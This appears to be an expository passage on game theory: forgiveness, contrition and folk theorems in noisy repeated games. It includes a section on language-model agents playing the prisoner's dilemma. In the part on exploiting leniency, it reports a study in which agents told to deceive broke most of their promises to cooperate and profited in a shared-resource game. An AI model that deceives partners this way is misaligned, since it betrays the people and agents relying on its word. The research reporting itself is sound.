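Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared forgiveness with two other ways of coping with noise, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift (also called Pavlov), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. A contrite tit-for-tat player who defects by accident does not retaliate in turn when the other player punishes it, and both then go back to cooperating. A win-stay, lose-shift player repeats its last move if the other player cooperated and switches if the other defected. When both players use this rule and one defects by accident, the victim switches to defection and the offender keeps defecting. Each has then seen the other defect, so both switch back to cooperation.

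How well each repair works depends on the kind of error. The next table counts the defections that a single error causes in the running example, including the accidental one, assuming that both players use the same strategy and no second error occurs. Each defection lowers the pair's combined payoff by 4.

| Strategy | One accidental defection | One cooperation misread as defection |
|---|---|---|
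| Tit-for-tat | No end | No end |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 0.8) | 1.25 on average | 0.25 on average |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | No end |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 | 3 |

Contrition fails after a misreading because neither player knows there was an error. B sees a defection that never happened and retaliates. A knows that it cooperated, so it takes B's move as unprovoked and retaliates in turn, and they keep alternating retaliations as tit-for-tat players do. Generosity and win-stay, lose-shift don't require either player to know who made the error.

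Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a choice, the kind of error that suits contrition. They concluded from tournaments, simulations of changing populations and theoretical analysis that generous tit-for-tat is highly effective when the other players have not adapted to noise, and that contrite tit-for-tat restores cooperation even faster when they have. This is partly because an accident between two contrite players leads to two defections, compared with an average of three between two generous players, whose forgiveness can't safely exceed 1/3 with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. But when a partner using plain tit-for-tat slips, a contrite player gets caught in alternating retaliation, while a generous player eventually breaks the cycle.

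Win-stay, lose-shift is more sensitive to the payoffs. Against an opponent who always defects, it cooperates every other round. In the running example, the defector averages 3.5, less than the 5 from mutual cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the defector averages 3, the same as from mutual cooperation, and any player who discounts the future does better by defecting.

### What people do

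*How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, by Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, found that noise reduces people's cooperation when their partner plays strict tit-for-tat. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied which strategies people choose for themselves under noise. They had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round. The computer reversed players' choices with a known probability. Players learned when their own move had been reversed, but not when their partner's had.

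As in the running example, cooperating had a fixed cost and gave the partner a fixed benefit. The researchers varied the benefit-to-cost ratio, which is 5 in that example. The table compares the players' behaviour in the last four games of each session with the highest forgiveness that would still deter defection, calculated with the same formula.

| Benefit/cost | Error rate | Highest safe forgiveness | Cooperation in all rounds | Return to cooperation after punishing |
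|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | None | 32% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 0.24 | 49% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 0.39 | 61% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 0.62 | 59% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.67 | 82% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.71 | 78% | 19% |

At a ratio of 1.5, even strict tit-for-tat narrowly fails to deter defection. Fudenberg and colleagues report that permanent defection is the only equilibrium at this ratio, and that it was also the most common strategy and earned the most. At higher ratios, people cooperated more, and cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones.

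In the last row, where there were no errors, players could safely have forgiven the most, but they forgave much less than players who faced errors at the same ratio. They also kept cooperating after a partner's first defection only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent at an error rate of 1/16 and 66 per cent at 1/8. Many players said afterwards that they had put the first defection down to error.

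Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which of 20 strategies best accounted for these choices. At a ratio of 4 and an error rate of 1/8, the most common cooperative strategy was tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. It had a share of 20 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for plain tit-for-tat and 23 per cent for permanent defection. At an error rate of 1/16, 42 per cent of players waited for three defections in a row before defecting. Nobody seemed to use win-stay, lose-shift, even where it was an equilibrium. Lenient players mostly seemed to count defections rather than forgive at random, as generous tit-for-tat does, though the researchers call their test of this a first step. According to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016.

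### What language models do

Experiments with language models have mostly used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and reversed 10 per cent of moves. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies, which they turned into code and played against each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each style of prompt. The table shows the average payoffs when cooperative strategies played each other, alongside calculated values for three simple strategies.

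| Both players use | No errors | 10% of moves reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | 3.00 | 2.89 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | 3.00 | 2.74 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4o strategies, direct prompt | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4o strategies, real-world scenario | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet strategies, direct prompt | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet strategies, real-world scenario | 2.64 | 2.51 |

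When prompted directly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote cooperative strategies that did worse under noise than plain tit-for-tat. Its strategies did much better when the prompt described a situation such as a trade negotiation instead of a game. Willis and colleagues take this as a sign that the model then made more allowance for accidents.

They also simulated populations of 12 agents in which more successful agents tended to replace less successful ones, until all had the same attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated this in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* with four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Populations that started with equal numbers of each attitude became entirely aggressive in 2 to 27 per cent of runs without noise and 14 to 40 per cent with it. Noise raised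 the share for all 12 combinations of model and prompt. The share would be 33 per cent if attitude made no difference to success, so noise usually removed much of the disadvantage of aggression without making it an advantage. The results rest on one set of strategies per model, and each company's own model also wrote the code, so weak strategies are hard to tell from weak programming.

Models can also choose their moves round by round. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small model from Google, play 30-round games with and without short messages. In one silent game, an agent defected in round 6 to test its partner. The two then retaliated out of step, much as tit-for-tat players do, and ended in unbroken mutual defection. Agents told only to maximise their own payoff returned to cooperation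 after mutual defection with a probability of 0.09 across all the silent games and 0.22 in the games with messages. Messages let an agent say that it meant to cooperate, which gives its partner some of the information that contrition depends on. The experiment used one model and 15 games for each pairing, so it is weak evidence of how larger models would behave.

### When an opponent can exploit leniency

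Messages also gave dishonest agents an excuse. Agents that Tirapongprasert and colleagues had instructed to deceive broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate. This did them little good in the prisoner's dilemma, because a partner could stop cooperating with them, and in simulated populations with messages the deceivers died out. Messages did help deceivers in a four-player game with a shared resource, where the other agents had to keep cleaning up the resource for their own sake and couldn't exclude a deceiver from the benefit. A single deceiver among three agents instructed to be benevolent earned 7.13 per round with messages, against 3.76 without.

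Predictable leniency is also easy to exploit. A player who defects every second round never triggers tit-for-two-tats and, without errors, would average 5.5 in the running example, compared with 5 from mutual cooperation. Fudenberg and colleagues found that this alternating strategy beats tit-for-two-tats at every ratio they tested, so the most common form of human leniency in their experiment was not an equilibrium. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this weakness by forgiving at random. Each defection then carries the same risk of retaliation, which players can set just high enough to make defection unprofitable. To do this, they must be able to retaliate with any chosen probability and withhold enough from the offender to outweigh the gain from defecting. A program in a single game can also randomise its response to a bad report, but the best amount of forgiveness there has to be worked out separately.

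## When does noise leave every cooperative outcome within reach?

In the running example, trigger strategies and generous tit-for-tat reduce each player's payoff by at least p/(q − p) at any δ. But patient players can often get as close as they like to 5 each, even with a poor signal, if it helps them tell which player's conduct changed. They can then respond to a bad signal by moving payoff from one player to the other instead of reducing the total.

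### Today's payoff and a promise

The proof of this result uses a method from *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti, 1990). A strategy for a repeated game specifies an action after every possible record of past signals. This makes for too many strategies to check one by one, so the method is to search for payoffs instead.

Suppose that the players condition their moves only on the public record. A perfect public equilibrium is a set of such strategies from which no player gains by deviating, whatever the record so far. After any signal, the players face the same infinite game again, so the payoffs they can then expect must also be equilibrium payoffs. An equilibrium payoff v therefore splits into what the players get today and what today's signal promises them for the future. If they make the moves a today, player i gets

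vᵢ = (1 − δ)uᵢ(a) + δ Σ ρ(y | a)wᵢ(y),

where uᵢ(a) is today's payoff, wᵢ(y) is the payoff promised after signal y, and the sum runs over all signals. The promises must also deter deviations. If player i switches to another move, today's payoff and the probabilities of the signals both change, and the new total must not exceed vᵢ.

A set of payoff pairs is self-generating if the players can support every pair in it with promises from the same set. For example, take the pairs (5, 5) and (1, 1) when players see each other's moves exactly. To support (5, 5), they cooperate today and promise (5, 5) again if both do so, but (1, 1) if anyone defects. This deters defection if δ is at least 1/5. To support (1, 1), they defect today and promise (1, 1) whatever happens. Neither pair needs a promise from outside the set, so the players can keep these promises forever.

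Every payoff in a bounded self-generating set is an equilibrium payoff. Without the bound, players could support an impossible payoff by promising a slightly larger one each following day, forever. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5–6*, compares the method to dynamic programming, which also replaces a long plan with a choice for today and a value for the future.

The method finds all the equilibrium payoffs at a given δ. It starts with every feasible payoff pair that gives each player at least its hold-down level. It discards the pairs that players cannot support with promises from this set, then repeats with the smaller set until the set stops shrinking. Karabegovic applied it to the noisy prisoner's dilemma described earlier. At δ = 0.9, the set settled after 44 repetitions, but its shape became so complicated that the first 17 repetitions took about 64 hours before the program began simplifying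 the outline.

Pearce and colleagues also proved that the set of equilibrium payoffs grows with δ, and that players need only promise payoffs at the set's extreme points, a result they called the "bang-bang" property. The randomised trigger strategy is similar in that it leaves payoffs unchanged after most bad signals and occasionally drops them to the worst level.

### A signal that cannot show who defected

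Suppose both players see a single signal, which is bad with probability p if both cooperate and q if either defects. Let M be the highest joint payoff they can get in a perfect public equilibrium without randomised moves.

If both cooperate today, they get 10 between them. To deter each player from defecting, the promise to that player must be lower after a bad signal than after a good one by at least (1 − δ)/[δ(q − p)]. Both players need this incentive and both respond to the same signal, so a bad signal must lower the joint promise by twice that amount. The joint promise after a good signal is at most M. Therefore

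M ≤ 10(1 − δ) + δM − 2p(1 − δ)/(q − p),

which simplifies to M ≤ 10 − 2p/(q − p). With p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the players get at most 9.5 between them, or 4.75 each if they share it equally. If a player defects today, they get at most 6 between them in that round, so starting with a defection cannot take M above 6.

This calculation covers unequal treatment as well as symmetric trigger strategies. If a bad signal moved payoff from player 1 to player 2, player 1 would have a reason to cooperate, but player 2 would gain from a bad signal and have even more reason to defect. As Wolitzky points out, a bad signal is equally strong evidence against both players, so it isn't a useful basis for transfers.

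Randomising helps a little in some games. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) considers a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Karabegovic's, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2. A bad signal has probability 0.1 if both cooperate, 0.2 if one defects and 0.9 if both do. Without randomising, even very patient players can get at most 1 each if their payoffs are equal. They can raise this to 1.04 if each defects about 5 per cent of the time. When one player defects, the signal becomes much more informative about the other, which makes up for the payoff lost through the extra defections.

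### The conditions of the folk theorem

In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) identified what a public signal must reveal for patient players to avoid such losses. Their theorem uses two conditions on the signal probabilities.

**Individual full rank** means that a player's different moves can be distinguished statistically by the signals they produce. When the other players' behaviour α₋ᵢ is fixed, the lists of signal probabilities ρ(· | aᵢ, α₋ᵢ) for player i's moves aᵢ must be linearly independent, so that no list is a weighted combination of the others. Otherwise, a player could replace one move with a mixture of others without changing the signal probabilities.

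**Pairwise full rank** means that the traces also show whose move changed. If players i and j have mᵢ and mⱼ possible moves, the table combining their lists must have rank mᵢ + mⱼ − 1, the number of linearly independent rows. One row is always redundant because the case in which nobody deviates appears in both lists.

In the running example, each player has two moves, so the required rank is 3. A single good-or-bad signal has only two possible values, so the rank cannot exceed 2. Now suppose the players see two public reports, one about each player. Each report is bad with probability 0.1 if its subject cooperated and 0.5 if its subject defected, and the errors are independent.

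| | Both good | Only 1's bad | Only 2's bad | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Player 1 defects | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Player 2 defects | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The three rows are linearly independent, so mutual cooperation has pairwise full rank. The other combinations of moves pass the same test.

Naghizadeh and Liu apply the theorem to their rating system for firms. They assume that the number of moves and signals is finite and that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. They also assume that every combination of moves that gives an extreme feasible payoff has pairwise full rank for every pair of players, that the behaviour that holds a player down has individual full rank, and that the hold-down payoffs are inefficient. Under these conditions, for every payoff v in the interior of the set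 of feasible payoffs above the hold-down levels, there is a threshold δ* < 1 such that v is a perfect public equilibrium payoff for every δ between δ* and 1.

The theorem does not cover the payoff pair (5, 5), because that pair is a corner of the feasible set, but it does cover payoffs of 4.99 each.

The conditions hold as long as the traces differ, even slightly. Suppose a defection raises the chance of a bad report from 10 to 11 per cent. With a single signal this weak, the loss under a trigger strategy would be 1/(1.1 − 1), or 10, which is more than cooperation is worth. With a separate report on each player, sufficiently patient players can still get almost 5.

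### Moving payoff instead of destroying it

When only one player's report is bad, the players can move a fixed amount of future payoff from that player to the other. If both reports are bad or both are good, they move nothing. Naghizadeh and Liu derive this pattern for equally weighted players and find that the amount, measured as a payoff in a single round, is the gain from defecting divided by q − p. In the running example it is 1/0.4, or 2.5. Defecting raises the chance of a bad report by 0.4, so the defector loses 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 on average, which equals the gain from defecting. If both cooperate, each is as likely to receive 2.5 as to lose it, so the false alarms don't change either player's average payoff.

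Cooperation is simpler to sustain when players can pay each other. In a scheme from Wolitzky, a player with a bad report pays the other, and both defect forever if anyone refuses to pay. With payments of 2.5 in the running example, each player's average payoff is exactly 5. Refusing to pay saves 2.5 now but loses 4 in every later round, so paying is worthwhile if 2.5(1 − δ) ≤ 4δ, which requires δ to be at least 0.385.

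Without money, the players have to make transfers through their moves, which is harder. From mutual cooperation, which pays (5, 5), the only way to make player 1 worse off and player 2 better off is for player 2 to defect while player 1 cooperates. Player 1 then loses 5 and player 2 gains only 1, so most of the transfer is wasted.

Players can avoid this waste by setting aside a few rounds in which one of them will defect alone, initially half for each player. Reassigning one of these rounds from player 1 to player 2 changes the payoffs from (6, 0) to (0, 6), which transfers 6 units without changing the total. Each reserved round yields a total of 6 instead of 10, but the players need only enough of them to cover the difference between the two tallies of bad reports, since false alarms about one player cancel false alarms about the other.

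### Why patience does the work

A rough calculation shows how small this reserve can be. Suppose the players settle accounts after a block of T rounds, transferring 2.5 units for each bad report. If both cooperate, each can expect 0.1T bad reports. The difference between their tallies has a standard deviation of √(0.18T), and the table uses a reserve large enough to cover three standard deviations. The calculation leaves out discounting within the block and the extra incentives players need during the reserved rounds.

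| Rounds in block | Expected bad reports per player | Difference covered | Reserved rounds | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 13 | 11 | 4.78 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 127 | 106 | 4.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,273 | 1,061 | 4.998 |

With a hundred times as many rounds, there are a hundred times as many false alarms, but the typical difference is only ten times as large, so the share of reserved rounds falls by a factor of ten. δ has to be close to 1 because the players must care about payoffs far enough ahead for the false alarms to cancel. Strategies that pool many rounds before rewarding or punishing anyone date back to Roy Radner's work in 1985. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 8* that they are good enough to prove a folk theorem, though not exactly optimal.

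The theorem's own proof adjusts the promised future payoffs after every round. A penalty worth 2.5 in a single round changes the average future payoff by only about 0.025 at δ = 0.99, and by about 0.0025 at δ = 0.999. If a set of payoffs has a smooth, curved boundary whose best equal point is just below (5, 5), a transfer this small moves along an almost straight line, so it loses hardly any joint payoff. That loss shrinks with the square of 1 − δ. Cooperating today yields slightly more than the target, and this surplus shrinks only in proportion to 1 − δ. Once δ is high enough, the surplus covers the loss and the set can support itself.

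A punishment based on a single signal about both players falls on both at once, so one player's loss is never offset by the other's gain, and each still loses 0.25.

### What a single game offers instead

When one program reads another, it is clear whose conduct the report concerns. In this respect, noisy inspection resembles the pair of separate reports that makes transfers possible in the repeated game. However, the single game has no long future from which to make those transfers.

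The game has only four outcomes, and the players can at most randomise among them. After a bad report, a program can lower the suspect's expected payoff by 2.5 by withholding cooperation half the time. Its own player gains only 0.5, so the joint payoff falls by 2. With any penalty of this kind, the suspect loses 5 units for every unit the other player gains. Moving from mutual cooperation to lone defection lowers the joint payoff by 4.

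Programs with access to a shared lottery could imitate the reserved rounds by agreeing that, with some probability, one of them defects alone, and using the reports to choose which one. But false alarms can't cancel out over many rounds in a single game, so that probability would have to be 5/6 for one bad report to shift 2.5 in expected payoff from one player to the other. Each player would then average only 3.33, well below what it would get if both programs ignored bad reports and cooperated, although ignoring them would leave defection unpunished.

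Payments outside the game would remove the difficulty. According to Fudenberg and colleagues, their results also apply to one-shot games with transferable utilities, in which one player can give payoff to another without loss. If a contract made the subject of a bad report pay the other player 2.5, conforming players' payments would balance on average, and they could keep the full 5. Someone would have to enforce the contract, however, because a one-shot game has no later round in which to punish a refusal to pay.

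### How much patience, and how many players?

Poor signals sharply raise the δ that the folk theorem requires. In the block calculation, reaching a payoff of 4.9 each takes about 450 rounds when q is 0.5 and about 720,000 when q is 0.11.

Wolitzky describes a joint result with Sugaya that generalizes this trade-off. They measure the precision of monitoring by χ². To compute it, they divide the squared change that a deviation causes in each signal's probability by that signal's original probability, then add the results. For a report in the running example, χ² is (q − p)²/[p(1 − p)], or 1.78 for the better signal and 0.0011 for the worse. If χ²/(1 − δ) is small enough, players do almost what they would do in a single round. If it is large enough, a folk theorem holds. The worse signal is about 1,600 times less precise, so 1 − δ must be about 1,600 times smaller to give the same ratio.

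Meeting more often therefore doesn't have the same effect as caring more about the future. A firm that checks its rivals' sales every day instead of every month has a higher δ from one check to the next, but it also learns less at each check. If precision falls as fast as 1 − δ, their ratio stays the same, and players can typically sustain only partial cooperation.

Large populations face a related problem when everyone sees only an aggregate signal. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, borrow a condition called differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. Here it limits how much one player's move can affect the signal. For every event E, the probability P(E) after one move and P′(E) after another must satisfy

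P(E) ≤ e^ε P′(E) + γ,

and the same must hold with the two moves exchanged. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, they prove that in any perfect public equilibrium no player could gain more than (ε + γ)δ/(1 − δ) in the current round by changing its move. A player gives up an immediate gain only because of what others may do later, and if its move hardly affects the signal, it hardly affects what they do.

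For example, suppose 10,000 players see the share who cooperated, plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. One player's move changes the probability of any event by at most 0.0004. At δ = 0.99, the bound is 0.04, so nobody cooperates if defecting gains more than 4 per cent of the payoff scale. With 1,000 players the bound is 0.4, which rules out much less. This is compatible with the folk theorem, which fixes the number of players and lets δ approach 1, because the anti-folk theorem fixes δ and lets the number of players grow. The anti-folk theorem also rules out little when each player has a separate and accurate public record, since one player's move then has a large effect on that record.

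### Less precise knowledge, or no shared record

The basic theorem assumes that players know the payoffs and how likely each signal is after each combination of moves. In *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010) relax both assumptions. They look for strategies that remain an equilibrium whatever the true payoffs and signal probabilities are, and give conditions on the signals under which a folk theorem still holds.

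Players may also be unsure of δ, perhaps because they don't know how long their relationship will last. Cavounidis and colleagues study Blackwell equilibria, in which the same strategies remain optimal at every δ above some threshold. With public signals and no public coin toss, this requirement almost always rules out randomised moves, except where the players are playing a Nash equilibrium of the single round. Players randomise only when they are indifferent between moves, and promises that make them indifferent at one δ generally fail to do so at another. The small improvement from 1 to 1.04 in their prisoner's dilemma therefore disappears.

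Most of the folk theorem still holds for Blackwell equilibria. If every combination of non-random moves has pairwise full rank and the signals meet a further technical condition, these equilibria can reach every payoff in the interior of a slightly smaller set. The set is smaller because players cannot always randomise to hold down another player's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, players can do this by simply defecting, so two separate public reports are still enough for payoffs close to 5.

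The requirement is much more restrictive when reports are private. Cavounidis and colleagues prove that when players see independent private signals, permanent defection is the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. Generous tit-for-tat shows why, because the 44 per cent forgiveness rate calculated earlier for p = 0.1 and q = 0.5 makes a player indifferent between cooperating and defecting only when δ is 0.9. If δ is 0.95, the player prefers to cooperate even after a bad report and has no reason to retaliate. If δ is 0.85, the player prefers to defect from the start.

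Communication can replace the missing public record. Naghizadeh and Liu use a folk theorem by Kandori and Matsushima, in which players announce their private signals after each round. An announcement affects only other players' future payoffs, so nobody gains by lying. The theorem applies only with more than two players, because a third has to help judge which of the other two deviated.

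## Why would a player act on a bad report that it believes to be mistaken?

Patient players can cooperate despite noise as long as they respond to bad reports as agreed, but they may have little reason to do so. In an equilibrium without randomised moves, each player knows that the other is conforming, so a bad report must be a false alarm. But if a player ignores bad reports for that reason, the other can defect without consequence.

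By Bayes' rule, a player who was certain that the other would conform remains certain after a bad report. The report multiplies the odds of a deviation by q/p, where q is the probability of a bad report if the other player deviated and p is the probability if it conformed. If p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the odds rise fivefold, and a 10 per cent suspicion becomes 36 per cent. But if the odds were zero beforehand, they stay at zero. A more accurate signal doesn't change this unless p is exactly zero, because only then does a bad report prove a deviation.

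The player learns nothing about the past from the report, so its best response depends on what the other player will do next. That depends on whether the other player has seen the same report.

### Public and private reports

In Green and Porter's price wars, every firm knows that weak demand is to blame, but each raises its output because it expects the others to do so. Trigger strategies with a public signal work the same way in the running example. After a bad signal that starts the punishment, each player expects the other to defect, so it would get 0 by cooperating and gets 1 by defecting. The players use the signal to decide when to switch, whether or not they believe anyone deserves to be punished.

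Now suppose that each player gets a private report, with p = 0.1, q = 0.5 and independent errors. Both plan to cooperate until their first bad report and then defect forever. Player 1 gets a bad report after round 0 but knows that player 2 cooperated. Because errors are independent, player 1's report doesn't change the 10 per cent chance that player 2 also received a bad one, so player 2 has a 90 per cent chance of cooperating in the next round. At δ = 0.9, starting to defect is worth 1.82 to player 1, while continuing to cooperate is worth at least 2.37. Player 1 therefore does better by ignoring the report, so player 2 can defect in round 0 without consequence.

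*The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* (Jehiel and Samuelson, 2023) points out that this happens however precise the private signals are. It traces the general result to Hitoshi Matsushima, who assumed that private signals are independent, that players don't randomise, and that a player acts the same way after any two records that lead to the same beliefs about what the other has seen. Under these assumptions, players in any equilibrium of the repeated game play a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game in every round, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that they always defect.

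Relaxing any of these assumptions may restore cooperation. George Mailath and Stephen Morris restored it by letting the players' signals be highly correlated. A player with a bad report can then be almost sure that the other has one too, so it punishes for the same reason a firm does in Green and Porter's cartel.

### Making bad reports believable

If signals are independent, players can make bad reports believable by sometimes defecting. Tadashi Sekiguchi, and later V. Bhaskar and Ichiro Obara, built equilibria on this idea. At the start, each player secretly chooses at random between a trigger strategy and permanent defection, so a bad report is evidence that the other player chose permanent defection. If the initial probability of that choice is 10 per cent, a bad report from the signal above raises it to 36 per cent and a good one lowers it to 6 per cent. The players must choose permanent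 defection with a probability that makes the two strategies equally profitable, because otherwise they would not be willing to randomise.

These strategies are hard to analyse because each player's beliefs depend on everything it has seen. Ely and Välimäki (1999) avoided the problem by making beliefs irrelevant. They proved that patient players with sufficiently accurate private signals can reach any feasible payoffs above the hold-down level in the prisoner's dilemma, even if the signals are independent. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) generalised the approach. An equilibrium is belief-free if each player's plan for the remaining rounds is optimal whatever the other player has privately seen.

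When generous tit-for-tat forgives as often as it can while still deterring defection, every plan is worth the same against it. For p = 0.1, q = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the forgiveness rate is 44 per cent and that value is 4.75. A player facing this strategy therefore loses nothing by punishing a bad report, even if the player is certain that the report is false.

Since a player's own choices don't change its total payoff, the other player's strategy determines it. In the running example, that strategy can set the payoff anywhere between

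1 + (1 − q)/(q − p) and 5 − p/(q − p).

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the range is 2.25 to 4.75. As p approaches 0 and q approaches 1, it widens to the whole interval from 1 to 5, which is why the construction needs accurate signals. Ely and colleagues reach feasible outcomes that give one player more than 5 by letting the set of optimal moves change from round to round. They also found that the prisoner's dilemma is unusually favourable, because in most other games belief-free equilibria don't support a folk theorem even as the noise vanishes.

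Players with poor signals can pool them over many rounds. Over 100 rounds, the signal above gives about 10 bad reports on a player who always cooperates and about 50 on one who always defects, so a threshold of 25 separates the two almost perfectly. Jehiel and Samuelson explain that Matsushima and Yuichi Yamamoto extended the belief-free results to less accurate signals by replacing each round with a review phase of this kind. The signals must be independent, because otherwise a player could learn from its own reports how its review was going, and would have no reason to keep cooperating if it expected to pass or fail whatever it did.

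Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, removed most of these restrictions. He proved that the folk theorem holds for two-player games, apart from exceptional cases, if each player can receive enough different signals. The players don't need messages or a public lottery.

### The trouble with indifference

An indifferent player is willing to punish but has no positive reason to. Many economists doubt that cooperation could last long if it depended on such indifference.

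One difficulty is that the players must know δ exactly. Cavounidis and colleagues show that only defection can be sustained without this knowledge. This follows from a short argument about the first round in which a player's move depends on chance or on its private record. All moves before that round were fixed, so if signals are independent, the player can learn nothing about the other's record from its own. The player must therefore be indifferent between its possible moves. To remain indifferent at every high δ, it must also be indifferent when only the current round counts. This is impossible in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting always gives a higher payoff in the current round.

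The same argument does not rule out cooperation in every game. Cavounidis and colleagues give an example using the hawk–dove game, in which two doves get 4 each, a hawk gets 5 against a dove's 1, and two hawks get nothing. If the opponent plays hawk half the time, both moves yield an average of 2.5, whatever δ is. Their players play dove in odd rounds. In even rounds they respond to reports that are 90 per cent accurate, so that a conforming player faces a hawk exactly half the time. A player who plays hawk in an odd round gains 1, but then faces a hawk 94 per cent of the time in the next round and loses an average of 1.33.

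Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, considers what happens when a few members of a population switch strategies. Suppose that everyone uses generous tit-for-tat with 44 per cent forgiveness, and a few players start defecting in every round. The defectors get 4.75 against forgiving players, the same as forgiving players get against one another. But a defector gets 1 against another defector, while a forgiving player gets 0.25. Defectors therefore earn more on average however few or many they are, and they spread until nobody cooperates.

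Heller proves that in the prisoner's dilemma all belief-free equilibria except permanent defection are unstable in this sense, and extends the objection to the randomised equilibria that Bhaskar and Obara constructed. He concludes that no mechanism known at the time produced stable cooperation with independent private signals, but leaves open whether a new one could. Some equilibria with highly correlated signals are stable, as are those in which players tell each other what they have seen.

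The theory also makes the odd prediction that players punish less often when their signals are better, because they must do so to stay indifferent. At δ = 0.9, generous tit-for-tat players should punish 56 per cent of bad reports if q − p is 0.4 but only 25 per cent if it is 0.9. Heller cites an experiment by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama in which people instead retaliated more when monitoring was more accurate.

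A common defence of randomised strategies is that players are never exactly indifferent. Small private differences in their payoffs decide each choice, which looks random to an outsider. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008), in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, tested this defence on Ely and Välimäki's strategies, which respond only to the previous round. They found that once payoffs vary in this way, no equilibrium with one-round memory comes close to these strategies. Strategies with unlimited memory can reproduce them but are much more complicated.

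Communication can give players a strict incentive to follow their strategies instead of leaving them indifferent. In *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2024), players publicly report their signals after each round. The paper gives conditions for a folk theorem in which any deviation that matters, whether in a move or a message, lowers the player's payoff by at least a fixed amount. Small errors in players' payoff estimates then don't change what they should do.

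Jehiel and Samuelson instead assume that players slightly misunderstand their opponents. Each player consults a record of earlier games, which shows the moves but not the private signals, and estimates how often people cooperate before and after the first defection. In the paper's small example, people cooperate five times out of eight before it and one time out of four after it. A player who applies these averages to its opponent expects that defecting will make the opponent much less likely to cooperate, even if the opponent has not noticed the defection. This mistaken belief can deter defection where a correct one would not.

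### Bagwell's first mover

The same problem arises when players meet only once but one of them moves first. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studied a game in which a follower sees the leader's move with slight noise. Bagwell's example can be read as a story about two firms, where the leader can expand or hold back and the follower can yield or compete. The payoffs appear in Turocy (2016), *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. The leader's payoff comes first.

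| | Follower yields | Follower competes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader holds back | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower cannot see the leader's move, the leader holds back because, whatever the follower does, holding back gives the leader 1 more than expanding. The follower then competes, and each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's move exactly, the leader does better by expanding, because the follower's best reply is to yield, which gives the leader 5.

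Now suppose that the follower's report is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If the follower is sure that the leader will expand, it treats a report that the leader held back as an error and still yields. The leader can then hold back and get 6, so the follower was wrong to be sure. If neither player randomises, the only equilibrium is the one in which the leader holds back and the follower always competes. This is the same outcome as when the leader's move is completely hidden, and it holds even if the error rate is one in a million.

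*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out randomised strategies. When noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with exact observation. The paper also proposes a theory of how players choose among equilibria, which selects this mixed equilibrium.

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) gives formulas for a similar game that also fit Bagwell's payoffs. If reports are wrong with probability ε, the leader expands with probability 1 − ε. The follower always yields after a report of expansion, and yields with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε) after a report of holding back. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the leader holds back 1 per cent of the time, so a report of holding back is as likely to be true as false. The follower is then indifferent between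 yielding and competing, and competes about half the time after such a report. This is enough to deter the leader from holding back more often. The leader's average payoff is 4.99, and with 10 per cent errors it is still 4.88.

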